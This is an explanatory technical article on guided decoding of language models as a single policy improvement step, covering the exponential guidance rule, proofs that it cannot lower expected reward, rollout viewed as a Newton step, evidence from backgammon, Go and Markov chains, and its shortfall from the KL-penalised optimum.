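# How much alignment can one policy improvement step over a base model deliver?

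## What is a policy improvement step on a language model?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws the next one. Developers who want text that is better by some measure usually retrain the model. They can also leave its weights unchanged and alter the sampling. A separate scoring function rates possible continuations of the unfinished text, and the sampler makes the highly rated ones more likely. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) call this guided decoding in *Don't throw away your value model!*. It is a token-level method in the terminology of *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), unlike best-of-n, a sequence-level method that draws n whole responses from the unmodified model and keeps the one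 with the highest reward.

In dynamic programming, the mathematics of making decisions in sequence, a policy is a rule that fixes what to do in every situation. A policy improvement step evaluates an existing policy from each situation, then builds a new one that favours the actions with the highest expected reward if the old policy makes all later decisions. Guided decoding is a step of this kind when the old policy is the language model and a continuation's score is the average reward the unmodified model would go on to earn. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) draws the same connection for models that generate recommendations instead of prose.

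### Text generation as a decision problem

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, state the decision problem in its usual form. The state is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far. The action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the prefix and is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from sampling the policy. A response ends with a special end-of-sequence token or at a maximum length. Its last token earns a reward, and every earlier token earns zero.

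The reward is a number assigned to the finished response. For a mathematics problem, it can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For conversation, it usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements of which of two responses is better. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2024) used such a model for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in another test rewarded length, with a reward of log(number of tokens / 1,024).

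Here, a policy is better aligned when its expected reward is higher under some stated reward. Mudgal and colleagues use this sense when they speak of aligning content "to rewards". A model that learns to pad its answers is therefore better aligned to the length reward. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a broader sense, in which aligned assistants are safe, helpful and reliable, and respect human preferences. A later section examines the gap between the two senses.

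The base policy, written π_ref, is the unmodified language model, treated as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. The base value of a prefix s, written V(s), is the average reward of the base policy's completions of s. If the reward is always 0 or 1, V(s) is the probability that a completion succeeds.

The advantage of a token is the base value of the prefix with the token added, minus the base value of the prefix before it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) gives an example in which a single reasoning step supplies the key idea, and the model always reaches the right answer from there. Most steps in the paper's sample of competition problems barely change the chance of success.

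A policy also has an advantage, which is the average advantage of the tokens it might draw. For the base policy this average is zero, because V(s) is the mean value of the extended prefixes under the base policy's probabilities. A policy can therefore improve on the base policy only by giving tokens different probabilities.

KL divergence measures how far the new policy π departs from the base policy π_ref. At a prefix s, it is the sum over all tokens z of π(z | s) · log(π(z | s) / π_ref(z | s)), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts weight on tokens that are unlikely under the base policy. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the token-level divergences, averaged over the responses that the new policy writes. Mudgal and colleagues expect a model that drifts far from its starting point to get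 worse at other things, which is the reason to track the divergence.

### The guided decoding rule

Guided decoding multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the base value and rescales:

π_λ(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) · exp(λ · V(s, z)) / Z(s)

V(s, z) is the base value of the prefix with token z appended, and Z(s) normalizes the probabilities to sum to one. The factor λ is the guidance strength. At λ = 0 the rule returns the base policy. Many papers use its inverse, η = 1/λ, which is the reward penalty per nat of KL divergence.

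The exponential is not an arbitrary choice. Suppose that a designer may change the distribution of the next token only, and wants λ times the advantage minus the KL divergence to be as large as possible. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the rule above is the unique answer. The argument is short. For any distribution π over the next token, λ times its mean value minus its divergence from the base policy equals log Z(s) minus its divergence from π_λ. The first of these terms does not depend on π, and the second vanishes only when π and π_λ coincide. (The objective also subtracts λV(s), which is the same for every π.)

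Take a prefix with three possible next tokens and λ = 2.

| Token | Base probability | Base value | exp(2 × value) | Product | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.895 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.605 | 0.26 |

The products sum to 2.316, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The mean value under the base policy is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. The guided probabilities raise it to about 0.49, an advantage of 0.13, with a KL divergence of 0.14 nats from the base policy. Token A has by far the lowest value but is still the most likely, because the base policy gave it a probability of 0.6.

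Stronger guidance raises the mean value, but each further gain requires a larger increase in divergence from the base model. At λ = 10, the mean value reaches 0.88 and the divergence 2.0 nats. As λ goes to infinity, the rule always picks C, which gives a value of 0.9 and a divergence of log 10, about 2.3 nats. This greedy limit is the textbook policy improvement step, and a finite λ gives a softened version of it. A token with base probability zero remains impossible at any guidance strength.

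### Where the base values come from

The direct way to estimate a base value is to have the base policy complete the prefix many times and average the rewards. This suits text well because a language model can resume from any point given the prefix, whereas most simulated environments can restart only from the beginning, as Kazemnejad and colleagues point out. The average is unbiased for any number of completions, and more completions make it less noisy.

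*On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025), which dates from the 1990s, describes a backgammon program that plays out each candidate move to the end of the game many times. A fixed base player makes every later move, and the program then picks the candidate with the best average result. Backgammon players call each of these simulated games a rollout, and the whole method now goes by that name. A typical position offers about 20 legal moves, whose values often differ by about 0.01 points, so a reliable choice takes 10,000 or more trials per move. To handle this much computation, the program ran on a supercomputer and dropped hopeless candidates early.

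Estimating values by sampling is similarly compute-intensive for language models. *ExTra* (2026) sampled 16 completions from each of 600 prefixes, 9,600 in all, just to estimate how promising those prefixes were. Guided decoding needs a value for every candidate token at every position. With 20 candidates per position, a 500-token response and 16 completions per candidate, that takes 160,000 completions for a single response. Even then, the estimates are imprecise. When the true chance of success is one half, 16 completions give a standard error of 0.125, too large to separate two tokens whose values differ by a few hundredths.

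So most systems train a scorer in advance, a network that takes a prefix and predicts its base value. Its target is the same quantity that the average over completions estimates. *TPPO* (2026) makes this point about the value networks of reinforcement learning.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, built an early scorer of this type for attributes that a finished text either has or lacks, such as formality. Their classifier reads an unfinished text and predicts whether the complete text will have the attribute. To train it, they cut each example into all its prefixes and give every prefix the label of the finished text. One of their tasks was to complete rhyming couplets, with a rule-based checker for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. For this task they sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium, the base model. In one example, predicting the complete text helped the system place a rhyme with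 "fear" on the tenth syllable of a line. After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed too early, so the system wrote "pretty" first.

Unlike the guided decoding rule, FUDGE multiplies the base probability by the predicted probability of the attribute, with no exponential and no λ. If the classifier were exact, then by Bayes' rule FUDGE would sample from the base policy's responses conditional on their having the attribute. If the values in the three-token example are chances of success, FUDGE gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. To save time, Yang and Klein score only the base model's 200 highest-ranked tokens.

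Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, keeps the prefix scorer and puts it into the exponential rule. They train it in either of two ways. The version that they call CD-FUDGE draws a response from the base policy, obtains its reward r, and minimises

½ Σ_t (V_θ(s_t) − r)²

where s_t is the prefix after t tokens and V_θ is the scorer. Every prefix of a response thus has the same target, the reward of the one ending that happened to follow. A single target may be far from the base value. But similar prefixes recur with different endings, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average over those endings, which is the base value.

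CD-Q, their own proposal, replaces r with a target built from the scorer's predictions one token ahead:

½ Σ_t (V_θ(s_t) − v_t)², with v_t = Σ_z π_ref(z | s_t) · V_θ(s_t, z)

At the end-of-sequence token, v_t is the actual reward. The training program treats v_t as a fixed number during each update. Information about the reward then spreads backwards from the ends of responses towards their beginnings. The training responses need not come from the base policy, because its probabilities enter through the weights in v_t. The trainer must still query the base model to get those probabilities. But the scorer's mistakes enter its own targets, and *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes learning of this kind as notoriously unstable with deep networks.

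The trained scorer can guide the choice of single tokens or longer blocks. In the blockwise variant, the base policy proposes K continuations of M tokens each, and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted value, then repeats the process from there.

### Why it counts as one step

"One step" means one round of evaluating a policy and improving on it. The improved rule still applies at every token of the response. But the values it uses are calculated as if the base policy will write the rest of the response, when under guided decoding the improved policy writes it.

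The three-token example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one more token settles success or failure, and that the base policy picks the winning token with probability 0.2 after A, 0.5 after B and 0.9 after C. Applying guidance with λ = 2 to that last token as well raises these probabilities to 0.65, 0.88 and 0.99, so the guided policy's expected reward is 0.82. The earlier figure of 0.49 is the expected reward from guiding only the first token and leaving the last to the base policy. But the guided policy still chooses the first token using the base policy's values, which make A look much worse relative to C than it is under guidance. A second step would measure the guided policy's values and use those to choose again. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a learned scorer, which it retrains on responses collected from the guided policy.

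Policy iteration repeats rounds of this kind, and a rollout is the first round. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (Li and Bertsekas, 2024) applies that first round to transformers, with the probability of the whole text as the reward. The base policy always picks the most probable next word. The rollout policy tries every possible next word, lets the base policy complete the text after each one, and picks the word whose completed text is most probable.

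The notation in the controlled decoding paper obscures this point. Mudgal and colleagues call their value function V*, which normally means the value of an optimal policy, but they define it as an average over completions by π_ref, so it is the base value. Their theorem calls the guided policy optimal, which is true for the one-token problem described above, where the base policy takes over after the next token. Liu and colleagues use the same guided rule and symbol but define V* as the average reward under the optimal policy, which they say earlier methods approximate with the base policy. Zhou and colleagues object to controlled decoding because guidance by the base value need not lead to the policy with the best balance of reward and KL divergence over whole responses.

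Not every score in the exponent produces a policy improvement step. Some methods apply a reward model for finished responses directly to unfinished text. The formula looks the same, but the score may not be the value of any policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a rollout is guaranteed to improve because it starts from the value of an actual policy, while a one-step lookahead from an arbitrary score has no such guarantee.

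Theory guarantees that a step of policy iteration improves the policy, but not by how much. Tesauro and Galperin were surprised by the size of the gain in their backgammon experiments, where a simple network that lost 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, a strong program, played about evenly with it when rollouts chose the network's moves.

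## Why can one step not lower the expected reward?

The base value of a prefix is the average value of the tokens that the base policy might write next. At least one of those tokens has a value as high as the average, so a policy that always favours the high-valued tokens cannot have a lower expected reward than the base policy. The proof assumes exact base values rather than a network's estimates of them.

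### The greedy step

In the greedy limit, the policy picks the token with the highest base value at every prefix. Let V_g(s) be the reward it earns when it completes the prefix s. The claim is that V_g(s) ≥ V(s) at every prefix, including the bare prompt.

Li and Bertsekas prove this by backward induction, which starts at the ends of texts and works towards the beginning. Their base policy always writes the most probable word, but the argument also works for a base policy that samples. A finished response leaves nothing to choose, so V_g and V both equal its reward. Now take an unfinished prefix s, and suppose that the claim already holds for every prefix that is one token longer. If z* is the greedy choice, then

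V_g(s) = V_g(s, z*) ≥ V(s, z*) ≥ Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · V(s, z) = V(s)

The first inequality is what we supposed about longer prefixes. The second holds because the largest of several values is at least their average. Responses have a maximum length, so finitely many of these steps lead back to the prompt.

For text, the greedy policy earns at least the base value of the prompt on every response, not just on average. Appending a token has no random outcome, so the base value never falls as the greedy policy writes, and at the end of the response it equals the reward. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the base policy has any chance of success, the greedy policy always succeeds.

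This result assumes exact values, which can be infeasible to estimate by simulation. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a chain of 50 states in which two of the three moves lead away from the goal. A player who moves at random needs about 10^15 steps on average to reach it. The exact values for this random player rise towards the goal, so a player who always moved to the neighbouring state with the highest value would go straight there. But any feasible number of simulated random walks would almost certainly miss the goal, so every estimated value would be zero.

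### The sampled step

Guided decoding at a finite λ still sometimes samples tokens with below-average values, so the proof needs Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma. The lemma expresses the difference between two policies' expected rewards in terms of the advantages of one of them. Their version covers infinite-horizon problems with discounted rewards. For a response y of T tokens, the lemma's proof takes a few lines.

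Let s_0 be the prompt and s_t the prefix after t tokens. The base value of the finished response is its reward r(y), so the changes in base value from token to token add up to

r(y) − V(s_0) = Σ_t [V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)]

Each term on the right is the advantage of one token. Averaging both sides over the responses that a new policy π writes gives the lemma:

expected reward of π − V(s_0) = E_π Σ_t A(s_t; π)

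Here A(s; π) is the advantage of π at s, and the left side is the total gain over the base policy. The sum equals this gain exactly, even though the values on the right are computed as if the base policy will finish the response.

A new policy therefore does at least as well as the base policy if its advantage is nonnegative at every prefix it reaches. The guided rule meets this condition at every λ. Its advantage equals the covariance, under the base policy, between a token's value V and exp(λV), divided by the normalizer Z(s). V and exp(λV) both increase with V, and two increasing functions of the same random variable never have negative covariance (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024, *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*). When λ is positive, the advantage is zero only if all tokens the base policy might produce have the same value.

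In the three-token example, guiding both tokens at λ = 2 raises the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.82. On average, the first token contributes 0.13 of this 0.46 rise and the second contributes the remaining 0.33.

The same condition applies to the blockwise variant of Mudgal and colleagues. If the values are exact, the best of K sampled blocks is on average worth at least as much as one random block.

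### How the gain relates to drift

The guided rule also ties the size of the gain to the distance between the two policies. Taking logarithms of the rule gives

log(π_λ(z | s) / π_ref(z | s)) = λV(s, z) − log Z(s)

Averaged over the guided policy's tokens, the left side is KL(π_λ‖π_ref), the divergence defined earlier. Averaged over the base policy's tokens, it is −KL(π_ref‖π_λ), the divergence in the other direction with a minus sign. Subtracting the second average from the first removes log Z(s) and leaves λ times the advantage. Summing over the response then gives an exact formula for the gain:

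gain = (1/λ) · E_{π_λ} Σ_t [KL(π_λ‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_λ)]

with both divergences taken at s_t. Neither can be negative, which proves the improvement theorem a second time.

At the first token of the example, the divergences are 0.137 and 0.120 nats. Half their sum is 0.1285, which equals the rise in the mean value from 0.36 to 0.4885. At a fixed guidance strength, a guided policy that stays very close to the base policy therefore raises the mean value very little.

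*Rewarding Progress* (2024) similarly splits the gain from a reinforcement learning update on reasoning problems into a KL divergence, the logarithm of a normalizer and a term for the advantages of a second policy. The last term is subtracted, so a positive KL divergence does not prove improvement in this setting.

A bound on single responses follows from the same rule. The density ratio of a response is the number of times more likely the guided policy makes it than the base policy does. It is the product over all tokens of exp(λV(s_{t+1})) / Z(s_t). By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z(s_t) ≥ exp(λV(s_t)). Putting this into the product makes the intermediate values cancel, and what remains is

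π_λ(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp(λ · [r(y) − V(s_0)])

So guided decoding makes every response that earns less than the prompt's base value less likely than under the base policy. In the example, a failed response is at most exp(−0.72) = 0.49 times as likely, and choosing token A and then failing is 0.28 times as likely. A successful response is at most 3.6 times as likely.

For rewards of 0 or 1, adding up the probabilities of the failed responses gives a minimum gain. The guided policy fails with probability at most (1 − V(s_0)) · exp(−λV(s_0)). In the example, this bound is 0.31, while the true failure rate is 0.18. If the base policy answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, the guided policy is guaranteed to answer it correctly at least about 3% of the time at λ = 2. The general theory has no such minimum, but one exists here because appending a token is deterministic and the reward has only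 two levels.

Averaging the logarithm of the bound over the guided policy's responses shows that the KL divergence of whole responses is at most λ times the gain. In the example, the divergence is 0.45 nats and the limit is 0.92. The gain is therefore at least η = 1/λ times the divergence, so the guided policy is no worse than the base policy even after subtracting a KL penalty of η per nat.

### No worse than the base can still be far from the best

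The performance difference lemma also gives the gap in expected reward between the best policy and the base policy, which is the sum of the base advantages along the best policy's path. The guided policy collects advantages along a different path. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. A policy can have small advantages on the states it usually visits and large ones on states that only a better policy would reach.

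Li and Bertsekas give an example in which one step gains nothing. Three states stand for words, and the aim is to find the most probable sequence of N moves. State 1 repeats with probability p > 0.5 and otherwise leads to state 2. State 2 leads back to state 1 with probability p and otherwise to state 3, which always repeats. The base policy always makes the most probable move, so it stays in state 1. With p = 0.6 and N = 100, its sequence has probability of about 6.5 × 10^-23. The sequence that goes through state 2 to state 3 and stays there has probability 0.16.

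The rollout policy misses this sequence. It evaluates a move to state 2 as if the base policy chose every move after it, and the base policy would go straight back to state 1. The move looks worse than staying, so the rollout policy stays. Looking two moves ahead is enough to find the best sequence. In a two-state example from the same paper, state 2 always leads back to state 1, and one-step rollout is optimal.

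Approximate dynamic programming has a standard bound on how far a one-step lookahead can fall short of an optimal policy. Let ε be the largest difference, at any state, between the values used and the optimal policy's values. The errors can overestimate the chosen action by ε and underestimate a better one by ε, so each decision can lose up to 2ε in value. With a discount factor γ, which multiplies rewards by γ for each step of delay, the total shortfall is at most 2γε / (1 − γ). Without discounting, the shortfall for a response of T tokens is at most 2εT.

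This bound is uninformative when the base values are far from optimal. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that from some prefix a perfect ending exists but the base policy almost never finds it. Then ε is close to 1. For a 500-token response, the bound on the shortfall is then close to 1,000, although no policy can fall short by more than 1. The bound would guarantee a shortfall below 0.1 only if the base values were within 0.0001 of optimal at every prefix.

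By the improvement theorem, the improved policy is at least as good as the base policy, so it also falls short of optimal by at most ε. The standard bound is tighter than this only if γ is below one third, and text generation normally has no discounting. Kakade and Langford quote a bound of the same form in which ε is instead the error in estimating the base policy's values, and that version matters for learned scorers.

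### Rollout as a Newton step

Single steps often work much better than the loose bounds guarantee. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) offers an explanation based on Newton's method for solving equations. The method replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess, solves the resulting linear equation and takes the solution as the next guess. Close to the answer, the error after a step is roughly proportional to the square of the previous error.

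In the Bellman equation, the optimal value of a state equals the value of the best action available there. For a fixed policy, the corresponding equation is linear, and its solution is that policy's value. Choosing the best action in every state amounts to switching among these linear equations. The greedy policy's equation is tangent to the Bellman equation at the value used to compute that policy. One Newton step from that value solves this tangent equation, so it gives the greedy policy's value.

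Bertsekas illustrates this with a control problem whose state is a single number x. Setting all the coefficients to 1 makes it simple enough to calculate by hand. The controller adds u to x at each step, which incurs a cost of x² + u², and the goal is to minimize the total cost. For the policies considered here, the total cost starting from x is K · x², where K is a constant that depends on the policy. The lowest possible K is 1.618.

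| Policy | Share of x removed per step | K | Excess over the best K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10% | 5.316 | 3.698 |
| After one improvement step | 84% | 1.752 | 0.134 |
| After two improvement steps | 64% | 1.619 | 0.001 |

The first step removes 96% of the excess cost, starting from a poor policy. This is partly because the curve in this problem is almost flat above the solution, so nearly any workable base policy leads to a good result. Bertsekas reports that this also holds for control problems with more dimensions.

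The fast convergence occurs only if the starting value is near the solution. When lookahead with an approximate value performs poorly, Bertsekas writes, it is usually because the value lies outside the region where Newton's method converges. He recommends a more powerful network for the values or a longer lookahead. Rollout from an actual policy is safer because the improvement theorem rules out a loss, but the gain can still be zero, as the three-state example shows. Bertsekas also warns that dropping candidate actions at the first step of a lookahead can do serious damage, because only that step acts as the Newton step. Approximations at later steps matter less.

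The Bellman equation for choosing tokens is less convenient than the one in the control problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes its graph as made of flat pieces, with kinks where the best action changes. *Warm-Start Actor-Critic* (2023) cautions that standard convergence results do not apply directly, because the equation may not have a derivative at some points. Bertsekas relies on extensions of Newton's method that allow for kinks. On a flat piece, the tangent matches the graph, so one greedy step reaches the optimum when the base values already rank an optimal token first at every prefix. Otherwise, we cannot calculate the gain from the Newton view.

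Sampled guidance smooths the kinks away. It is a Newton step on the Bellman equation of the KL-penalised problem, whose solution is the exponential value discussed in the next section. The KL penalty is zero for the base policy, so its penalised value is the ordinary base value, and the first Newton step from there is the guided decoding rule. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, analyse a closely related problem that penalises low entropy, meaning too little randomness in the policy. They prove that exact steps at first reduce the error by at least a constant factor each round. The error falls quadratically only after the policy has entered a small neighbourhood of the optimum. This result therefore does not guarantee the faster rate for the first step from a base model that is far from the optimum.

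### Evidence from backgammon and Go

Bertsekas supports the Newton view with game programs. The backgammon experiments of Tesauro and Galperin come closest to a pure test, because their program takes one improvement step from a known base player. They played full games and also measured the average number of points a player gives up per move over about 800 test positions. TD-Gammon had graded every legal move in these positions using its own extensive rollouts.

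| Base player | Loss per move | Loss with rollouts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Single-layer network with added noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 |
| Single-layer network | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
| Single-layer network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 |
| Multi-layer network, 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 4.8 |
| TD-Gammon, 80 hidden units | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 |

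A single step removed 60% to 85% of the loss. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the world's best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move on this test. Both multi-layer networks lost less than that with rollouts.

Tesauro and Galperin also noticed that stronger base players tended to reduce their loss by a larger factor, and suggested that this could reflect the superlinear convergence of policy iteration. The trend is much weaker than quadratic convergence would produce. If the remaining loss were proportional to the square of the initial loss, the ratio of initial to remaining loss would grow by the same factor as the initial loss shrinks. From the random player to TD-Gammon, the initial loss shrinks by a factor of 27, but the ratio grows only by a factor of 2.6. Noise from the limited number of trials may hide part of the effect. For the single-layer networks, they expected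 ratios closer to 5 from more extensive rollouts.

The last two rows also come from a different procedure, because the multi-layer networks were too slow to play every trial to the end. The program instead stopped each trial after 11 or 7 moves and used the network's own estimate of the position. TD-Gammon's result deserves some suspicion, as Tesauro and Galperin acknowledge, because the same network produced the grades.

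The theorem also covers backgammon only partly. The rollouts assume that the base player moves for both sides, so the guarantee applies only to games against that player. Rollouts still improved play against TD-Gammon, an opponent that the simulations did not represent. The best single-layer network lost to TD-Gammon by 0.32 points per game without rollouts and beat it by 0.04 with them.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares AlphaGo Zero with and without search. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the program reached 5,185. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. Silver and colleagues describe the search as a policy improvement operator. Bertsekas cites AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, as a leading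 example of how much improvement during play can add to a trained network.

However, the gap of 2,130 points comes from a search that goes well beyond a one-step rollout. The search explores a tree of moves and replies over many simulations, and uses the network's estimates to evaluate the positions it reaches. Bertsekas names long lookahead as the main reason for the success of such chess programs. Unlike a simple base policy, the network had also been through many rounds of improvement, because it was repeatedly trained to imitate the search results over 29 million games of self-play. AlphaGo Zero is evidence that searching with a good policy can beat the policy alone by a wide margin, but we can't tell from it how much of that margin comes from the first step.

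### Evidence from generating likely text

The experiments of Li and Bertsekas are closer to language models and use exact base values. Their base policy is deterministic, so one completion is enough to evaluate a candidate exactly.

The first experiments used 50 random Markov chains small enough to solve exactly, each with 100 states and five possible successors per state. The task was to find the most probable sequence of 100 moves from every starting state. Each method was measured by the geometric mean of the probabilities along each sequence, averaged over chains and starting states. Its score is the fraction of the gap it closes between the base policy and the optimum on this measure.

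The rollout variants, with lookahead of one to five steps, closed roughly 60% to 90% of the gap. Longer lookahead helped on average but made the result worse from some starting states. Stopping the simulated completions after 10 moves made the result only slightly worse. Double rollout, which uses the rollout policy as the base policy for another rollout, closed more of the gap than a single rollout. These averages are well above the worst case in the three-state example, although random chains may not be structured like language.

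For text, Li and Bertsekas used a GPT model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on the writings of the novelist James A. Michener. GPT-4 wrote 20 opening sentences in his style, and the model continued each for 200 words. At each position, the rollout policy chose among only the 10 most probable next words. One version of the policy completed the full text after each candidate, and another looked only 10 words ahead. Both produced more probable text than the base policy in all 20 cases.

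The improvement theorem explains part of this result. The 10 candidates always include the word the base policy would choose, so the best candidate is at least as good as that word and the backward induction still works. With full-length completions, a loss was impossible, so the informative result is the size of the gains, which Li and Bertsekas call substantial. The theorem does not cover the shortened version, so its 20 improvements out of 20 are a separate finding. The shortened version takes far less computation than the full-length one, but by their formula it still takes about 100 times as much as the base policy.

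The improvement theorem holds for any reward, whether or not that reward measures something valuable. For example, readers don't necessarily prefer more probable text. Li and Bertsekas write that it is unclear whether, and in which situations, a more likely sequence improves the output of a model like ChatGPT, and that there may be no objective measure of the output's quality.

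## How far does one step fall short of the best policy at the same KL price?

The improvement theorem compares the guided policy with the base policy. It gives no comparison with the best policy available when each nat of KL divergence costs η = 1/λ in reward. For that comparison, give every policy π the score

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − η · KL(π‖π_ref)

where y is a whole response and the divergence covers all its tokens. The base policy has no divergence from itself, so it scores V(s_0), the base value of the prompt. The policy with the highest score is the KL-penalised optimum, written π*. The shortfall of the guided policy π_λ is J(π*) − J(π_λ).

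### The best policy over whole responses

Suppose that a designer could set the probability of every possible response directly. The best choice would be

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/η) / Z

where Z is the base policy's average of exp(r(y)/η). *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalised text generation, derives this formula with a Lagrange multiplier and shows that the solution is unique because the objective is strictly concave. A shorter proof repeats the argument for a single token from the first section. Solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into J. For any policy π,

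J(π) = η log Z − η · KL(π‖π*)

The highest possible score is therefore η log Z, and any other policy falls short by exactly η times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) proves this identity for a single decision by a web agent. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the version for whole responses to measure how far a sampling method is from the best one.

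A language model sets the probabilities of tokens, but this costs nothing, because any distribution over responses is a product of next-token probabilities. To find those of π*, define the exponential value of a prefix s as

W(s) = η log E_ref[exp(r(y)/η) | s]

The average runs over the base policy's completions of s. Adding up π* over all completions of s gives the probability that the optimum writes this prefix, π_ref(s) · exp(W(s)/η) / Z. Dividing the probability of the prefix with token z appended by the probability of s leaves

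π*(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) · exp(W(s, z)/η) / exp(W(s)/η)

This is the guided decoding rule with W in place of V. Rohatgi and colleagues give essentially this proof and note that Yang and Klein had already used the identity in FUDGE.

### Why one evaluation of the base policy is enough

The exponential value is also the highest score that any policy can reach from s onwards. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves it by backward induction. At a finished response, W equals the reward. At an earlier prefix, the identity for one decision gives the best score as

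W(s) = η log Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · exp(W(s, z)/η)

Exponentiating both sides turns this into an ordinary average under the base policy. Nested averages combine, so the recursion reduces to a single average over complete base responses.

An optimal value normally depends on optimal decisions at every later point, which is why dynamic programming has to work backwards or iterate. Here the optimal value can be computed even though the base policy makes all the later decisions. Zhou and colleagues state this as a theorem for deterministic transitions and credit earlier papers, the oldest from 2018. The central idea appeared earlier in *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2006), which showed that an exponential transformation makes the Bellman equation linear when the cost of control is a KL divergence.

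Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, developed the idea for a controller that can change the probabilities of a system's next states but is penalized for the KL divergence from the system's passive dynamics, such as a random walk on a graph. Ordinary policy iteration solves a linear equation in every round, but these problems require solving one only once, which Todorov describes as computationally equivalent to "half a step of policy iteration". Text generation fits the framework because each token leads to exactly one new prefix, so choosing token probabilities is the same as choosing next-state probabilities. Random transitions outside the policy's control would invalidate this argument, as a later section explains.

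One evaluation of the base policy can therefore produce the exact optimum if it averages the exponentiated reward. Controlled decoding averages the reward itself, but both averages can use the same completions.

The two values agree when η is large. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the exponential value as running from the plain average reward at very large η to the best reward that the base policy can produce as η approaches zero. For moderately large η, expanding the exponential gives

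W(s) ≈ V(s) + Var(r | s) / (2η)

where Var(r | s) is the variance of the reward over the base policy's completions. The exponential value is never below the base value, and it is higher where the base policy's results are more spread out. A wide spread means that some completions are much better than average, and a guided policy can make those completions more likely.

### What the base value leaves out

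Zhou and colleagues construct a small tree to show what happens when a policy ignores this spread. At the first decision, the base policy goes left or right. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the base policy makes a second decision, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The right branch's value under the base policy is only 0.05, so the left looks twice as good. But the right branch's value is low only because the base policy usually chooses badly at the second decision. A policy that guides that decision too can get the reward of 1 almost every time.

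Let the base policy choose each branch half the time, and set η = 0.1. The exponential value of the left branch is 0.1, and that of the right branch is

0.1 · log(0.05 · e^10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.70

The optimum therefore goes right with probability 0.998. The policy from one base-value step goes right with probability 0.38, less often than the base policy, and then wins with probability 0.999. The expected rewards are 0.075 for the base policy, 0.44 after the step and 0.997 at the optimum. After subtracting the KL penalty, the scores are 0.075, 0.32 and 0.63, in the same order. The step achieves about 45% of the optimum's improvement in score over the base policy.

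The last column of the table gives the highest reward that any policy could earn with the same divergence as the one-step policy.

| η | One-step reward | One-step KL | Optimum reward | Optimum KL | Best reward at the one-step KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 2.17 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 1.16 | 0.997 | 3.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 3.69 | 0.38 |

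Much of the gap between 0.44 for one step and 0.997 for the optimum arises because the optimum diverges further from the base model. Two policies can have the same KL price and still diverge by different amounts. At equal divergence and η = 0.1, one step reaches 0.44 and the best policy reaches 0.53.

Strengthening the guidance by raising λ can also lower the reward, even with exact base values and a perfect reward function. The one-step reward peaks at about 0.47, near η = 0.15, and falls to 0.17 at η = 0.02. There the policy acts perfectly in the right-hand branch but enters it only 8% of the time. As η approaches zero, the policy always goes left and gets a reward of 0.1, which is still more than the base policy's 0.075, as the improvement theorem requires.

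The loss can be almost as large as the whole range of rewards. If the left branch gave a reward of 0.002 and the base policy won on the right with probability 0.001, the one-step reward would fall towards 0.002 as η approached zero, while the optimum's reward would approach 1.

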